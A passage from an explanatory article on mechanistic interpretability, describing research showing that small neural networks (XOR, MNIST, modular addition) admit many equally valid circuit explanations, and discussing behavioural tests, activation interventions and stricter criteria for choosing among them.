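The two XOR networks from the first section show how this can happen. The network $f$ checks whether one input is larger than the other, while $g$ checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. A larger network can contain both, add their outputs and answer "yes" if the total is above $\tfrac12$. If we delete either half, the other still gives the right answer for all four input pairs. Each half therefore qualifies as a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, although the two halves use different procedures.

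A single circuit can also have several interpretations. The first unit of $g$ has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. The unit computes OR if any positive value counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Only the OR interpretation is consistent with the output of $g$. In circuits with more units, many combinations of interpretations can be consistent with the output.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that gave only correct answers. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

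Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with a possible algorithm and looking for its intermediate values in the network. The usual test is to replace the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate value with those from another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

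As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but training on more than four brought no clear further reduction. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This also makes networks harder to compare. If thousands of explanations fit each of two networks, finding the same explanation for both, or different ones, is weak evidence of whether they share a mechanism. These experiments used very small networks and simple tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

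### Ways to narrow the choice

Testing networks on a wider range of inputs can rule out some explanations. BERT runs that looked alike on MNLI differed on HANS, and the two XOR networks give different answers at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Searching for inputs on which two networks disagree can be more efficient than testing a larger random sample. But HANS was useful because its designers already suspected particular shortcuts. Networks that agree on such a test may still differ in a way that nobody thought to test.

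A test of modular addition can cover every possible input. There are only 3,481 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 59, and two networks that are right on all of them can still use different procedures. Even when a wider test reveals a difference, it may not identify the cause. The runs that did better on pixelated pictures may use different features from the other runs, or the same features with different weights.

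Interventions on the internal activations test more directly which parts of a network affect its answer. In the network Konda examined, for example, the prime that received the most attention was not among the ten positions where exchanging activations had the largest effect. Interventions can also mislead, much as stitches can, because an exchange may change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Passing such a test also doesn't establish a unique mechanism, since incompatible algorithms have received perfect scores.

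Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In the combined XOR network, deleting one half lowers the total from 2 to 1 whenever the answer is "yes", so each half contributes to the output and a complete explanation has to include both halves. Simplicity is another possible criterion, but it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. It is unclear whether stricter standards would leave only one explanation, and whether anyone could apply them to a large model.

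Researchers can also stop looking for a unique mechanism and judge an explanation by whether it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree on every input and every intervention that matters for some purpose, researchers may not need to choose between them.

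This approach still requires deciding which inputs and interventions matter. On MNLI, the explanations "the network uses syntax" and "the network matches words" predict many of the same answers, but they predict opposite answers when the subject and object are swapped. An engineer who wants to correct a network's errors on swapped sentences also has to know which part of the network to change. Two explanations that predict its current behaviour equally well may lead the engineer to try different changes, only one of which may work.
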